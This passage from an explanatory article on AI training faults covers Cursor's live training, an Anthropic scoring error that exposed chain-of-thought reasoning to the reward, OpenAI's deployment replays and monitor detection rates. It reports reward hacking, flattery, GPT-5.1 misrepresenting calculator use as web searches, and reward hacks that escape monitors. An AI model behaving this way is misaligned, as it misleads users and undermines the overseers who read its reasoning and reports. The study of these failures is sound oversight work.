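Cursor argues that live training also makes reward hacking harder to hide, because people trying to get work done will object to a model that cheats. Users probably would object to broken tool calls, but their objections couldn't help while Cursor was discarding those examples. Users in the GPT-4o trial seemed to like the model's flattery, so they were unlikely to object to it. When Cursor tested the method in a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

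### Scoring code that could read Claude's reasoning

Anthropic found that a model's output could affect its reward in a way it should not have. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs of planned misbehavior. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, training may produce reasoning that scores well whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

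Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that a technical error gave the scoring code access to this reasoning in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. An episode is one attempt at a training task. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and technical problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, and its account does not explain how staff found it.

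The safety organisation Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's checks in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The post cites an earlier, separate error that had exposed reasoning in under 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6. It argues that reading 100 random inputs to the scoring code would probably have caught the larger error, though its author calls this account of events inside Anthropic speculation.

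If 8 per cent of inputs contain the reasoning, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of finding the smaller error. Anyone reading the sample would also have to know that the reasoning should not be there.

Redwood Research also proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checks whether the score changes. This resembles the noise test that Wager and colleagues proposed, but it would work better here because developers can score the same episode twice instead of waiting for the next round.

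Removing the connection may not remove its effects from later models, because they may persist through example answers, as with the goblins. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, which learned from still earlier ones. Some models far back in this chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic says this inheritance is the main indirect pressure it knows of on Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it has not published a measurement of how much of the old incentive's effect remains.

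### Replaying old conversations before a release

Developers can look for new behaviours before users encounter them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It found one new kind of misbehaviour, which it calls calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search.

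OpenAI said in hindsight that the replays would have revealed the behaviour before release, but it didn't give the cause in that statement. It has since included a test for the behaviour in its checks of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Predictions of how often known faults would occur had a median error of a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were around ten times larger. The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one message in 200,000.

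Replays might also have caught the increased use of "goblin", if someone had counted words. Suppose the word appears 2 times in 10,000 answers from the old model and 5.5 times in 10,000 from the new one, a 175 per cent increase. In 100,000 replayed conversations, the old model would use it 20 times and the new one 55 times, a difference of about four standard errors. Among 50,000 different words, chance alone would produce only about three differences that large.

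A new model writes differently in many harmless ways, so a list of words whose frequency changed would be long, and someone would have to decide which ones deserved attention. OpenAI had already counted uses of the word "goblin" in November 2025 and decided that they did not look especially alarming.

### Ordinary errors, found late

One could reasonably see these cases as ordinary training errors. Every reward signal only approximates what developers want, and they expect training to exploit the gaps. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and Cursor corrected its rewards. The goblins did little apparent harm. Much of the public evidence exists because the companies chose to describe their own mistakes.

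The delays in dealing with these problems are harder to dismiss. OpenAI's testers felt something was wrong with GPT-4o before its release. About four months passed between the first count of goblin mentions and the discovery of the Nerdy reward, and by then OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5. Anthropic's scoring error affected three models.

When a training loop has a fault, the number of models that begin training before anyone finds the cause matters more than the number of days that pass. At Cursor, a fault that goes unexplained for one day can pass through almost five versions of Composer. Cursor can also release a corrected version within hours, whereas OpenAI had to mask GPT-5.5's habit with an instruction.

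The published cases probably overrepresent habits that are easy to notice. "Goblin" is a rare, funny word that any program can count, but no single word marks a tendency to sound slightly too certain, and users may even prefer that tendency. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, the monitor detected about 90 per cent of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. The hacks it did not reliably detect included one in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepts it.
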